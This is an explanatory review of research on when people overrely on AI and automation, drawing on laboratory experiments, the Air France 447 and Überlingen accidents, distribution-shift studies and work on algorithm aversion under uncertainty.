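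Whether it is better to answer before seeing the AI's advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how much they overrelied on the AI. Among those who overrelied more, answering hard puzzles under the timer before seeing the advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70%. Those who overrelied less did about as well in either order. This analysis was exploratory, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) found that two questions with planted errors were enough to predict with over 90% accuracy who would overrely later. Matching the form of assistance to the person then improved accuracy among those who overrelied more.

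An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant effect of the timer when the advice came first (51% without it, 56% with it). Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer, and after a timed block they kept hurrying in the untimed one. If hospital staff do the same, comparing their busy and quiet hours would understate how much pressure changes their behavior.

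### Following a robot out of a fire

An emergency adds fear to the shortage of time. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. The robot pointed to a different exit from the door the participants had come in through. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the door they had entered through.

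The experiment can't show whether the emergency made people more deferential, because every participant faced the alarm, with no calm group for comparison. People might have followed the robot just as readily in a drill. The experiment does show that one recent failure was not enough to stop people from following a robot in an apparent fire. They may have assumed that a robot meant for emergencies had information about the building that they lacked.

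Salatino and colleagues did compare more and less urgent decisions. They gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, with or without an AI's recommendation. Neither the time limit nor the AI detectably changed how often they attacked. Participants reported feeling slightly less responsible when they had less time or when they had the AI. That could make people less careful, but feeling less responsible isn't the same as relying on the AI, and the results don't include how often participants followed its recommendations.

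### Do busy periods also make the AI worse?

A deadline affects the person but need not change the AI's output. In most of these experiments, the researchers kept the AI's accuracy the same across time limits. Rosbach and colleagues balanced the AI's errors between the timed and untimed images, Hua and colleagues planted two errors at each time limit, and the AI in the alien puzzles had the same accuracy throughout. The covariance between deference and AI accuracy across time limits was therefore zero by design.

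Time pressure can still let more errors through. Suppose that 30% of a hospital's scans arrive in busy periods and that the AI errs on 10% of scans at all times. Suppose also that staff accept 41% of its errors in quiet periods and 59% in busy ones, as in the puzzle experiment. They would then accept an AI error on 4.6% of all scans, compared with 4.1% if they were never rushed. If the AI's error rate in busy periods doubled to 20%, the figure would rise to 6.4%. Only 0.4 points of that 1.8-point increase would come from the covariance between the AI's error rate and staff's acceptance of its errors (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.18). The rest would come from the AI making more mistakes.

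An AI could plausibly do worse when staff are busy. A surge could bring sicker patients with several conditions at once, and hurried staff might give the AI poorer inputs. In an aircraft, the same fault can both rush the crew and feed bad data to the automation. But a busy period can also bring easier work. Most bags in an August airport queue may be ordinary holiday luggage, and most patients in a clinic's winter surge may have the same familiar virus. The AI's error rate could then fall just as staff began to rely on it more, which would make the covariance between reliance and error negative.

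No field study appears to have settled this by comparing an AI's error rate, and how often staff accepted its errors, in busy and quiet periods. A hospital could make much of this comparison with data it already has. It could group past scans by how many patients were waiting at the time, then check the AI's readings against biopsies and later scans. It would also need to follow up a random sample of patients whom both the AI and the doctor had cleared.

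Deadlines could also make people defer more in cases where the AI is wrong, even if they don't affect the AI's accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Levy and colleagues on clinical annotation, in which people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them. If the extra time helps people catch some errors, a strict deadline would take away most of it. Acceptance of wrong advice would then rise more on hard cases than on easy ones. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the deadline and the difficulty of the cases in the same study, using an AI that makes its own mistakes.

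## What happened when cockpit automation was wrong in unusual conditions?

On an airliner, one fault can make the automation less accurate and the crew busier at the same time. The autopilot, the stall warning and the displays that guide the pilots' steering all use measured airspeed. If ice blocks the airspeed probes, some of these systems switch off and others may give bad guidance, just as the pilots have to take over an aircraft they rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude. Aviation is a better place than the laboratory to look for deference and error rising together, because laboratory deadlines usually put pressure on the person without making the automation less accurate.

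Deference and automation error need not rise together, even in the cockpit. Pilots have other instruments and train for failures, and an alarm may make them more suspicious of the automation. An autopilot that has switched itself off can't mislead them. The danger comes from cues that stay on the screen after the fault, or that disappear and come back.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

The best-known experiments on automation bias used simulated flight tasks. In the one described earlier, nine of the 39 students with an automated aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none. According to Skitka, students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more unannounced events (0.44). The students reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining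 their mistakes to themselves.

The published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. That warning is fair for the events on which the aid failed, but the aid still raised students' overall scores. Whether a cockpit would be safer without such an aid depends on how much worse its failures are than the mistakes it prevents.

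Airliners have two pilots, but having a second person made no detectable difference to either type of error that Skitka measured in 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped with the monitoring and solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

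The same experiment tested some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no detectable effect. On average, students followed 3.84 wrong instructions after ordinary training, 3.31 after being told that they must verify every instruction, and 2.59 after being taught about both kinds of error. The last group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the lesson did not reduce the number of events that students missed.

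People might follow a wrong instruction because they don't look at the other instruments, or because they look but trust the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written emergency scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed the other failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down, knowing how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference.

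Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check them. If so, pilots should accept more errors when they have no time to check. But the students read about an emergency without time pressure, and were told about both sources and how reliable each was. In a real emergency, a pilot may see a conflicting gauge and still not take it in.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions, pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so crews' accounts of an incident may be unreliable.

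Skitka's flight tasks did not compare ordinary conditions with unusual ones, so they can't show whether people accept more errors when conditions are unusual.

### Telling pilots what is happening or what to do

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder came closer to testing that in a simulator study published in 2001. They compared two ways of presenting advice about ice on an aircraft. A status display shows what is happening, such as ice on the tailplane, and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display gives an instruction, such as to retract the flaps.

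Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, one had a command display and one had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Across the approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing better. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. Inaccurate information hurt performance particularly badly with command displays and in unfamiliar icing.

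This is better evidence than most because it includes a group without an aid. Unfamiliar icing is presumably harder for all pilots, but that alone would not make pilots with an aid perform worse than pilots without one. A pilot who doesn't know how a certain kind of icing should feel also has little basis for checking a wrong instruction. A command is even harder to check because it omits the diagnosis behind it.

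The study measured how well pilots handled the aircraft, though, not how often they accepted wrong advice. They may have followed wrong advice equally often in familiar and unfamiliar icing but recovered less well from the mistake when the icing was unfamiliar. The researchers also set the aid's accuracy, so the experiment can't confirm that a real aid would err more in unusual icing. That is plausible, since its designers would have less data on those conditions.

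Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard may be too strict, because a command saves the pilot the time needed to work out a response. Suppose that a correct command improves a pilot's score by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 40, while the corresponding figures for a status display are 6 and 15. The average effect then depends on how often the aid is wrong:

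| | Command display | Status display |
|---|---|---|
| Aid wrong 5% of the time | +7.5 points | +5.0 points |
| Aid wrong 30% of the time | −5.0 points | −0.3 points |

With these invented numbers, commands are better when the aid is wrong less than about 14% of the time. An aid that is rarely wrong in ordinary icing but often wrong in unusual icing might therefore work best if it gave commands in the first case and only a diagnosis in the second, provided it could distinguish the two.

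### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, describes the sequence. At 2:10:05, while the captain was resting, the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the fault began.

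The same fault overloaded the crew. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the sustained stall warning. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings did not match, but the messages that filled a central screen listed the fault's consequences and not its cause. The two co-pilots noticed that they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that failure.

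Each pilot's main display also had a flight director, a pair of green bars that show how to pitch and roll the aircraft to reach a target. It is a command display. The bars disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeed data and returned when the data seemed consistent again. The procedure that neither pilot called for includes switching the flight directors off. The BEA reconstructed what they showed:

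| Time | Flight director bars | Target for climb or descent |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:10:08 | Shown | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:08–2:10:17 | Hidden | |
| 2:10:17–2:10:21 | Shown | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:21–2:10:26 | Hidden | |
| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Shown | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:36–2:10:47 | Hidden, except for about a second | |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
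| After 2:11:40 | Hidden, except for a few seconds | |

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting at 2:10:51. For most of that time, the flight director bars on the screen showed a target that required the aircraft to climb, when the pilot needed to lower the nose.

When the flight director gave this last and most harmful guidance, it had returned with a climb as its target instead of the original cruising altitude. Bad airspeed data did not directly cause this guidance. By 2:10:46 at the latest, the probe on the co-pilot's side had cleared, and the two airspeeds that the BEA used to reconstruct the guidance were valid again. The 6,000 feet per minute that the flight director had shown earlier was about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, so the guidance now partly reflected the pilot's own mistake. The type of target appeared only in a small panel that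 neither pilot read aloud.

It is much less certain how far the pilot followed the bars. The BEA thought he "likely attempted to track" the horizontal bar, perhaps believing it would keep him at the cruising level. After the stall warning began, the aircraft's nose stayed close to the position the bar indicated and, on average, slightly above it. But he may also have been aiming for a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, which he could have remembered from the procedure for a stall during take-off. The bars indicated a similar angle, so his flying would look much the same whether he was following the display, his memory or both.

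Elsewhere the report is more cautious. It says it is "not sure" that the crew followed the flight director during the stall warning, or that they noticed the bars come and go. In its list of causes, the flight director is one of six possible reasons the crew did not act on the warning. AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), therefore goes further than the investigators did.

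The trouble also didn't start with the flight director. The pilot began pulling the nose up within seconds of the autopilot's disconnection, and the flight director's bars were hidden for most of the next ten seconds. A simulation showed that the aircraft's altitude would have changed little if he had left the controls alone. The BEA considered several explanations for his first reaction, including surprise, the distraction of keeping the wings level, and his earlier wish to climb. At most, the bars helped keep him from correcting the mistake.

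The crew may have trusted one automated cue too much, but they gave far too little weight to another, the stall warning. The warning was correct, yet neither co-pilot ever mentioned it. They may not have registered it among the other alarms, or they may have thought it was false because it had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, which would have made both the bars and his own nose-up inputs seem sensible.

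The warning then became misleading. The computers were designed to treat readings of the angle of the wings to the airflow as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by pulling up, and it stopped. As with the mammography software that marked nothing, the silence looked like reassurance, even though the emergency was at its worst.

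### Überlingen

Seven years earlier, a crew had made the opposite mistake. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were heading for the same point at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, gives the two crews coordinated instructions to climb or descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence:

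| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's pilots descended in response to TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew descended on the controller's instruction. A co-pilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board both died.

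The crew had reasons to follow the controller over TCAS. His instruction came seven seconds before the one from TCAS, they had already begun to act on it, and he repeated it. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although their rules also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. The BFU assumed that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not told them to descend first, which is plausible but can't be tested with a single accident.

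The controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew, and he was badly placed to notice the conflict earlier. A colleague was resting, so he was covering two workstations alone. Maintenance had disabled his direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres and the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. He did not know the alert was off, and without it his screen could look the same whether or not there was a dangerous conflict. A fault in the backup telephone system also made him spend longer than he intended trying to call an airport about another flight. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone. In this case, maintenance work rather than a blocked sensor weakened the automation, and it also helped to distract the controller who relied on it.

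After the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This makes sense because TCAS has to send two aircraft in opposite directions within seconds. If it only displayed the traffic, both crews might choose to descend. But under a rule like this, pilots will also follow most of the system's errors, so safety depends mainly on how rarely the system is wrong.

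The Tupolev crew's mistake does not count toward the covariance between reliance and error, because they rejected a correct instruction. It still matters for cockpit design, since teaching crews to distrust automation in emergencies could prevent an accident like Air France 447 but cause one like Überlingen.

### Why accidents cannot give rates

Investigators study flights that ended badly. If a crew notices a false cue and ignores it, the flight usually lands on time and may never generate a detailed report. A collection of accidents can therefore make acceptance of errors look far more common than it is, and can even reverse its relationship with unusual conditions. Here is an invented example:

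| | Ordinary conditions | Unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a wrong automated cue | 100 | 100 |
| Crew follows the cue | 40 | 20 |
| Flight ends in an accident | 0 | 5 |

In this example, crews accept wrong cues half as often in unusual conditions as in normal ones. But mistakes in unusual conditions are harder to recover from, so all five accidents happen then, and in all five the crew followed the automation. Someone who read only the accident reports would wrongly conclude that crews defer to automation more in unusual conditions.

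The BEA partly filled this gap by examining 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and none of the crews appears to have applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and almost all crews who heard it in such events found it surprising and irrelevant. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

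A very similar fault, followed by some of the same mistakes, usually did not end in disaster. In two of the 13 cases, crews switched the autopilot back on while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that this could make the autopilot move the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed. Accident records would not include these risky decisions to rely on faulty data.

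We can't calculate an acceptance rate even from these cases. The BEA chose them because it had crew reports and recorded data, and it left out several other known events that lacked enough information. In one of the excluded events, in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up after the probes iced over, set off repeated stall warnings and then pushed the nose down sharply. Crew reports also don't always show how serious an event was. Nobody knows how many other events went unreported, or how often the crews involved followed or ignored the flight director.

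Rates alone would not be enough, because the conditions that matter most in aviation are very rare. Suppose a sensor fault affects one flight in 10,000, and both the automation's error rate and the crew's acceptance rate are 50 percentage points higher on those flights. The covariance is then about 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 additional accepted errors per million flights. An airline that looked only at the average might dismiss this as negligible, although those 25 flights could account for most of its crash risk. The airline would need to weight each accepted error by the harm it could do.

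Airlines could learn more from ordinary flights, since recorders collect data on those too. To measure deference, an airline would have to find every flight on which an automated cue was wrong and compare the cue with what the crew did. The recorder on Air France 447 did not store the position of the flight director bars, so investigators had to reconstruct it. The BEA recommended that regulators require recorders to store it, along with more of the data shown to the pilot in the right-hand seat.

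## Do people notice when an AI meets cases unlike its training data?

A blocked airspeed probe sets off alarms, but many changes that make an AI less accurate come without warning. Suppose a hospital buys software for finding broken wrists. Its developers trained it on X-rays of adults and tested it on other adults, and it was right 95% of the time. The hospital then starts using it on children. Children's bones have growth plates, strips of cartilage that appear on X-rays as dark lines and can look like fractures. The software never learned to tell them apart, so it is right for only 70% of the children.

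This is a distribution shift. The 95% figure was correct for adults. If 30% of the patients are children, the software is right on 87.5% of all patients (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70%), but that average alone wouldn't show a hospital how badly the software did on children. The original tests give no rate for children, so someone has to check a sample of their X-rays.

The children's X-rays are an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In a concept shift, the right answer itself changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. In medicine, the same cough and fever may indicate a different disease once a new virus is spreading. A doctor can't detect this change by examining the patient more closely, because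 nothing about the patient is unusual.

An outdated accuracy figure can do harm because people respond to it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe can both affect their trust in it. Choosing the model with the best figure does not prevent harm either. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how a researcher took the most accurate models in one setting and looked for groups of cases that those models mostly got wrong in a second setting.

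### Noticing, inferring and acting

To catch the software's mistakes on children, a radiologist has to notice that these cases differ from its training cases, infer that it is probably less accurate on them, and rely on it less. She can fail at any step. She can see that her patient is a child but may not know that the developers trained the software only on adults. She may know this but assume that the software is good enough to read children's scans accurately too. Or she may doubt the software but accept its reading anyway because 12 patients are waiting. If 80% of radiologists noticed the difference, half of those drew the right inference, and half of those acted on it, only 20% would rely on the software less.

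People who notice that a case is unusual can also draw the wrong conclusion from it. A radiologist who rarely sees children may doubt her own judgment rather than the software's, and rely on the software more.

People seem to notice unfamiliar cases more easily in some kinds of data than in others. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw a score based on how far each input differed from the model's training data, and with practice they learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They did best with images and worst with motion data. Most people can see that a photograph is odd, but few know what ordinary motion data looks like. Because participants had the score to learn from, the study doesn't show how well people notice unfamiliar cases without help.

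### Relying more because the case feels hard

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) is one of the most direct tests of whether reliance rises as AI gets weaker, because it examines how people rely on a model under covariate shift. In a separate experiment on guessing professions from biographies, Zhang and colleagues report that people relied on the AI more for unfamiliar cases because they thought they were worse at judging them. People evidently sensed that these cases were different, but took this as a reason to doubt themselves.

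That answer is worrying for human oversight, but relying more on the model was still sensible if people's own accuracy fell further than the model's. Zhang and colleagues summarise the experiment in one sentence and give no accuracy figures for the people or the model, so their account doesn't show whether this happened.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies "consistently" point to more reliance when decisions are harder. That seems too strong, because the other evidence they cite is mixed. In a study by Parkes, people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, whether or not it was objectively complex, which fits Chiang and Yin's result. But Cao and Huang's participants looked at an AI's recommendations for longer on difficult tasks without agreeing with them more often.

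### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

A much larger experiment found people relying on the AI less in some unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple AI models on part of a dataset and tested people on both the familiar part and the part they had left out. They used three tasks:

- **Pretrial release.** Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release, by being arrested again or missing a court date. The AI had learned from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger ones were unfamiliar.
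- **Reoffending.** Participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The AI had learned from defendants aged 26 or over.
- **Professions.** Participants read a short biography and chose one of five professions. The AI had learned from biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The AI made its own mistakes. This is how often people and the AI were right when working separately:

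| | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's accuracy fell by 13.4, 9.4 and 7.5 percentage points. Liu, Lai and Tan chose the age and length limits to make these drops as large as possible, so the drops don't show how much a typical shift lowers accuracy.

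The two court tasks show how the self-doubt that Zhang and colleagues describe could mislead people. Participants working alone were about 5 points less accurate on young defendants than on older ones, so they had good reason to feel less sure about them. But the AI's accuracy fell by about twice as much or more. On pretrial release, the AI was 7.5 points more accurate than people on older defendants but slightly less accurate on young ones, so someone who turned to it out of self-doubt would have gained nothing.

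Participants mostly deferred less when the AI was less accurate. In both court tasks, the AI had a higher error rate on young defendants than on older ones, but participants agreed with it less often on the young defendants and accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. The covariance between the AI's error rate and acceptance of its errors was therefore negative.

In the profession task, by contrast, people agreed with the AI more on short biographies, which were unlike its training data, than on long ones. They also showed no sign of being better at rejecting its wrong answers on the short ones. People themselves did better on the short biographies than on the long ones. The AI still outperformed them by 8.2 points on the short biographies, so it was reasonable to agree with it often. But people agreed with it less on the long ones, where its lead was 20.6 points.

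The covariance would be small whether it was positive or negative. Half of the cases on the pretrial task were unfamiliar, so if people accepted wrong predictions 10 percentage points less often for young defendants, the covariance would be −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.134 × 0.10, or about 0.3 fewer accepted errors per 100 decisions. The AI made 13 more errors per 100 decisions on young defendants than on older ones, so some caution by its users could not make up for its lower accuracy on them.

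### Did they notice the shift?

Lower agreement on young defendants doesn't prove that anyone recognised them as unfamiliar to the AI. For all six groups in each task, Liu, Lai and Tan measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI. Three of those groups did not see the AI's predictions during the test, so they could not have been relying on them when they agreed.

Some of the fall in agreement would happen even if everybody ignored the AI, because two predictors agree less on yes-or-no questions as their accuracy falls toward chance. If people's errors on pretrial release were unrelated to the AI's, the two would agree on 54% of familiar cases (0.609 × 0.684 + 0.391 × 0.316) and 51% of unfamiliar ones.

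This can't explain why people accepted fewer *wrong* predictions about young defendants. By the same calculation, people ignoring the AI would match its wrong answers more often on unfamiliar cases (44%) than on familiar ones (39%). But people's errors may well be related to the AI's. Both might, for example, wrongly predict bad behavior from an older defendant with a long record. A fairer test of reliance would subtract the rate at which people who never saw the AI's predictions agree with them.

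A small pilot study by Liu, Lai and Tan suggests that people also reject an AI's predictions when its reasons clash with their intuitions. The study asked 15 people to think aloud as they worked, and they tended to disagree with the AI in such cases. The AI treated a drug charge as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release, and a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would not. One participant objected that a drug offence wasn't serious, and another thought a violent charge should have counted the other way. Neither objection concerned the ages in the training data. People who override an AI for reasons like these will sometimes catch its errors, but they will also reject correct predictions whose reasons they find strange.

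The main experiment therefore measures how people acted, not whether they noticed the shift or inferred anything from it. Their behavior also did little to improve accuracy. People with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, and never did significantly better than it on unfamiliar ones. The gap was usually smaller on unfamiliar cases, but on the pretrial task the gap between the AI and people working without it also disappeared, so the AI getting worse accounted for much of the change.

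### Letting people test the AI themselves

People might find an AI's weaknesses if they could experiment with it. Liu, Lai and Tan gave some participants interactive explanations. In the court tasks, these participants could adjust a defendant's details with sliders and menus and see how the prediction changed. In the profession task, they could delete words from a biography. Other participants saw only the prediction, with the most important details highlighted.

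Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate, although those who used them in the court tasks were more likely to call the AI's help useful. The explanations may have misled people. In an exploratory analysis of the court tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race and worse at identifying the details that most influenced the AI's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. In the pilot, some people ignored the controls unless prompted, while others spent a long time playing with them.

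The controls were also poorly suited to showing that a case was unlike the training data. Moving the age slider from 30 to 20 showed what the AI would predict for a 20-year-old, but not that the training data included no 20-year-olds. A sentence stating the ages in the training data would have been more informative.

### Learning from an AI's failures

People who don't know what an AI was trained on could still learn where it is weak by watching it fail. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, described earlier, made this unusually easy. Participants saw the ten diagrams in order from simplest to most complex or the reverse, with all the failures at one end. Before each result, they could earn 10 cents by guessing whether the tool would succeed, and afterwards they saw a summary.

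Participants then bid on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. For someone who cares only about average earnings, the best bid is 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If participants expected the success rate they had just seen, they should have bid 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. They actually bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents.

Low bids may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to write some bad ones. But if they thought their instructions would ruin 40% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, their bids should have fallen from 27 cents to 15, twice the actual drop. Participants learned that a tool with more failures was worth less, but they seem to have lowered their bids too little.

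It is less clear whether participants learned where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more because they are more surprising. The groups' average bids were similar, but that doesn't rule out learning. Someone who had seen the tool fail on all five complex diagrams and fully learned the pattern might bid nearly 50 cents for simple diagrams and nearly nothing for complex ones. Their average would be about 25 cents, the same as that of someone who learned only that the tool failed half the time and bid 25 cents for every diagram. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to compare each group's bids for simple and complex diagrams.

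Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI may have reacted differently. Among them, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same five easy failures. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that people who already expect AI to be uneven give less weight to a failure on a simple task.

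Anthis and colleagues propose that a strange pattern of failure matters less if people can see it clearly. For example, nobody is confused that a calculator can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation. Their experiment mainly tests whether people infer an AI's future accuracy from its past failures, and it points those failures out to them. At work, failures occur in no particular order, and people never discover some of them. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing errors that depend on less obvious features, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. That would be closer to a real distribution shift, such as a new scanner whose images look normal to a doctor.

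### Acting on what people know

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues gave people an AI's numerical predictions to adjust. Ideally, people would make larger adjustments on unusual cases than on ordinary ones. Suppose an AI's predictions are 2 units too high on ordinary cases and 10 too high on unusual ones. Someone who subtracts 6 every time will end up 4 too low on ordinary cases and 4 too high on unusual ones.

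The participants made roughly this mistake. People who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible predictions than people who saw only one kind. People could adjust reasonably well to unusual cases when they saw nothing else, but struggled when they had to switch between the two kinds. Telling them which cases were unusual cut their distance from the best predictions by about a third, which suggests that the problem was only partly a failure to notice unusual cases.

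Other evidence on whether people act on a warning is mixed. In the experiment with health data, participants were less willing to make a medical decision on a positive result when the model's score was low, and the effect was strongest for images. But *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people placed unwarranted trust in a system's recommendations even when they had information that its confidence was low. Four kinds of information about the system all increased their trust, so telling people more about an AI doesn't necessarily make them more careful with it.

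An experiment could separate these abilities by asking people, before they see the AI's answer, how unusual a case seems, how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. The last question matters because of Chiang and Yin's result. A person can correctly sense that a case is unlike the AI's training data and still defer to the AI if they think they are even less likely to be right.

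## Do forecasters rely on models more when the future is harder to predict?

Forecasters can often tell when a case is hard, unlike a radiologist who doesn't know that her software was never trained on X-rays of children's wrists. A planner, for example, knows that her sales forecast for a new phone is less certain than her forecast for printer paper. If doubt alone made people defer, forecasters would rely on models most where the future is least predictable.

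The strongest evidence suggests that people rely on models less when the future is harder to predict. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people, in which participants were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. In experiments described by Chicago Booth, where both researchers worked, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, the algorithm became less likely to make a perfect forecast, and people became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

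Reliance therefore fell as the algorithm's errors grew, which is the opposite of the pattern that weakens human oversight. But people who used their own forecasts instead lost accuracy, because nobody could beat this algorithm on average.

### Why uncertainty makes a gamble attractive

Dietvorst and Bharti attribute the result to what they call diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

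In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), about 250 people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with each possible result on a nine-point scale. Being off by one instead of exactly right lowered ratings by 2.30 points on average, while each further unit of error lowered them by at most 0.95. For a bet on the roll of a die, the first unit of error lowered ratings by 5.25 points and each later one by at most 0.20, which makes sense because people usually see such a bet as either won or lost.

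One way to write this preference is as a penalty $P$ that grows more slowly than the error $e$:

$$P(e) = e^{\alpha}, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

If $\alpha$ is ½, the penalty is the square root of the error, so a miss of 20 feels only 1.4 times as bad as a miss of 10. Here is an invented example with an algorithm that is steady and a person who is erratic:

| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable market** | | |
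| Error | Always 0 | 0 or 10, equally often |
| Average error | 0 | 5 |
| Average penalty | 0 | 1.6 |
| **Unpredictable market** | | |
| Error | Always 10 | 0 or 30, equally often |
| Average error | 10 | 15 |
| Average penalty | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The person's average error is 5 units larger than the algorithm's in both markets. The algorithm is perfect in the predictable market, so there is nothing to gain by taking a chance on the person. It is never exactly right in the unpredictable market, where the person's occasional exact answers outweigh some very bad misses.

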